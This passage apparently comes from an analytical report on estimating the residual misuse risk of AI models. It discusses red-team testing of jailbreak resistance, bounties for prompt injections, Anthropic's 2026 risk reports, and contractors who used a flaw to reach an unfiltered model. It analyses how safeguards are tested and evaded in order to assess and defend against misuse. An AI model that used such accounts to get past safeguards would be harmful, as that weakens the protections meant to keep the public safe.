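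Banning accounts during the test would slow it down, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A second team estimates this time by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. If a tester works for 30 hours and would have lost five accounts, and each replacement takes 6 hours, the developer records 60 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, that the second team can't use.

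The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested. This gives an estimate of how much time safeguards add to an attack, which goes into the formula as a delay.

Testers' effort can stand in for attackers' effort only if the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues want testers to be skilled, to earn bonuses for success and to own no shares in the company. The testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer may patch the jailbreaks they find, as it would after release, but may not otherwise train the safeguards on their attempts.

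Even excellent testers can miss jailbreaks, though, because there are so few testers. If one user in 1,000 would stumble on a working jailbreak, ten testers with the same odds would have a 99% chance of missing it, but about 1,000 of a service's million users would find it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, partly by paying outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

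Clymer and colleagues account for response time with a simulation in which novices start their attempts at different times and, on a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need a long time to make use of the model's help. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access to the model within one month of identifying the rising risk, which leaves two months to notice it. The developer has this margin only because the attack is slow. If a jailbreak let someone cause great harm in a few days, a one-month response would be far too slow, and they leave that problem to future work.

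They also leave out most of the routes in this account, because they consider only novices, one path to harm, and safeguards on a hosted assistant. An expert assessment has to support the claim that the model can't add much risk in any other way. A fine-tuning interface would need its own test.

Clymer and colleagues deal with theft in a single line. To support their claim that the safeguards will stay in place, they write that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. A state that wants to steal the model's parameters is an obvious exception, although it isn't one of the novices they consider. The line also covers only outsiders, whereas at Anthropic an internal setting switched off safeguards on the platforms its contractors used.

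The method is still useful because it gives the prompting row a better-founded number than a jailbreak time alone would, and it specifies what the developer must do when that number rises. The other rows still have to be filled in separately.

### What Anthropic's 2026 reports cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all the company's models, including those that only staff use, and four kinds of catastrophe, including chemical or biological attacks by individuals or small groups with limited resources. To assess that risk, Anthropic had outsiders and its own testers attack the classifiers on its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, and searched for publicly circulating jailbreaks. The report also describes security controls against theft and manual vetting of customers who are exempt from the filters. It sensibly includes Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model with lighter protection,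 because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", a conclusion about the harm as a whole, at least as far as its models contribute to it. Anthropic's 2025 report on the same kind of safeguards had made a narrower claim, that they greatly reduced the risk from publicly available universal jailbreaks.

Besides the marginal risk of its models, Anthropic gives an "absolute" risk, the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. An official would want the actual total, which differs because not all developers have those practices. Suppose ten companies with Anthropic's safeguards would together cause 1 unit of expected harm, but one of the ten has no safeguards and causes 5 units by itself. The absolute figure would still be 1, while the actual total would be about 6.

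The February report had no row for the contractor platforms described in the first section. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted in August that before April an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A few contractors on the same platforms had also used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the path had been open for several weeks by then.

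Anthropic was right to raise its February rating to "low" even though it had found no clear misuse, because an open route is risky whether or not anybody uses it. It also said that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely, which amounts to adding a row for routes that nobody has listed yet. But readers can't work out how large the risk in that row is from the words "very low" and "low", and they can't add such ratings together.

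Outside reviewers can find weak arguments before an incident exposes them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to some unpublished material when it reviewed another part of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of very low. That rating concerns a different harm, so the finding doesn't show that the biology rating was also badly argued. The trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not asked for one when the August report came out.

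Documents about single models have a narrower scope, and their conclusions often apply only to the model with its safeguards on. For example, in the system card (release report) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found the model somewhat easier to attack through prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but said that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic also ran a week-long live contest that paid outsiders for successful injections, so these attackers could at least adapt. The result offers some reassurance to a business that uses the protected version, but not to one that runs the model in an agent without those safeguards.

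Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. A residual-risk account needs a row for each form, because the filters on Fable don't stop someone who gets into a Mythos account. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview shows that the Mythos row can't be left at zero.

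### Errors to look for

The most common error is to draw a conclusion about total risk from evidence about safeguards alone, and a reader can find it by checking what the conclusion is about. The provider in the example could truthfully announce that its filters had stopped every novice from jailbreaking the model, even though those filters cut total harm by at most 47%, and possibly not at all. Evidence that "our safeguards greatly reduce jailbreaks" is only part of the evidence needed to show that "the risk of a biological attack is low."

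A good account also states what the testers knew, how long they had and whether they could change their approach after each failure. These details matter because several defences in earlier sections stopped nearly every ordinary attack but failed against people who had studied them. If an account gives only the attack success rate, the reader should treat it as a lower limit on what a capable attacker would achieve.

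An untested route is harder to spot because it usually leaves no trace in the document. The reader can check the document against a standard list, such as the eight routes in the first section. Some routes will be missing for a good reason; for example, a company that offers no fine-tuning doesn't need to test it. Where no reason appears, the entry should be a range, and the reader can work out how bad the row would have to be to change the conclusion. In the provider's case, someone willing to accept 12 expected harms could tolerate up to 22% of novices getting through the interface.

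Finally, a developer can use a safeguard on one route to justify a much wider release, which can add more harm than the safeguard prevents. In the example, the filters cut expected harm from 19 to 10 with 1,000 would-be attackers. If the provider then releases the model so widely that the number of attackers rises to 1,900, with the same mix of novices and experts, expected harm returns to 19. With 3,000 attackers, it rises to 30.

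### Whether protection leads to riskier conduct

Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected, and most of the evidence for it comes from traffic. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) is the classic study in its favour. Engineering estimates implied that annual road deaths in the United States would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman found that other changes, including riskier driving, had cancelled nearly all of that gain. Some of the data suggested that the devices had saved people inside cars while more pedestrians died.

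However, a later study of seat belts, Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found no significant sign that belts encouraged careless driving. Using records of belt use in each American state, it found that more belt use meant fewer deaths overall, although the effect was smaller than the government's estimate. Compensation therefore seems to depend on the measure and should not be assumed to always cancel the benefit.

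We can't learn much about AI companies from either study, because a driver may speed up a little without noticing, whereas a developer decides on a release in advance and often explains why. The two forms of Claude are a public example, since the one with extra safeguards is the one for general use. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. Both developers widened access only to the hardened form, which is more careful than releasing everything because one filter did well in a test.

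Whether such a release adds risk depends on what the developer would have done without the safeguard. If it would have released the model to everyone anyway, the filters in the example save 9 expected harms. If it would have kept the model to a few vetted customers, with 1 expected harm, then filters and wide release together add 9. Developers rarely publish that alternative, so an outsider usually can't tell which of the two happened. (The sums also leave out the benefits to legitimate users, which may be large and which the person accepting the risk should weigh.)

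A fixed risk limit can build risk compensation into a company's rules. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues may release a model whenever its estimated risk is below the limit. Better filters lower the estimate, so the developer can offer the model to more people or release a stronger one until the estimate is back near the limit. The public gets a more useful product at the same estimated risk, which may be a fair trade if the estimate is right. But if the estimate covers only the hardened route, each filter improvement lets the developer increase traffic on routes it hasn't measured.
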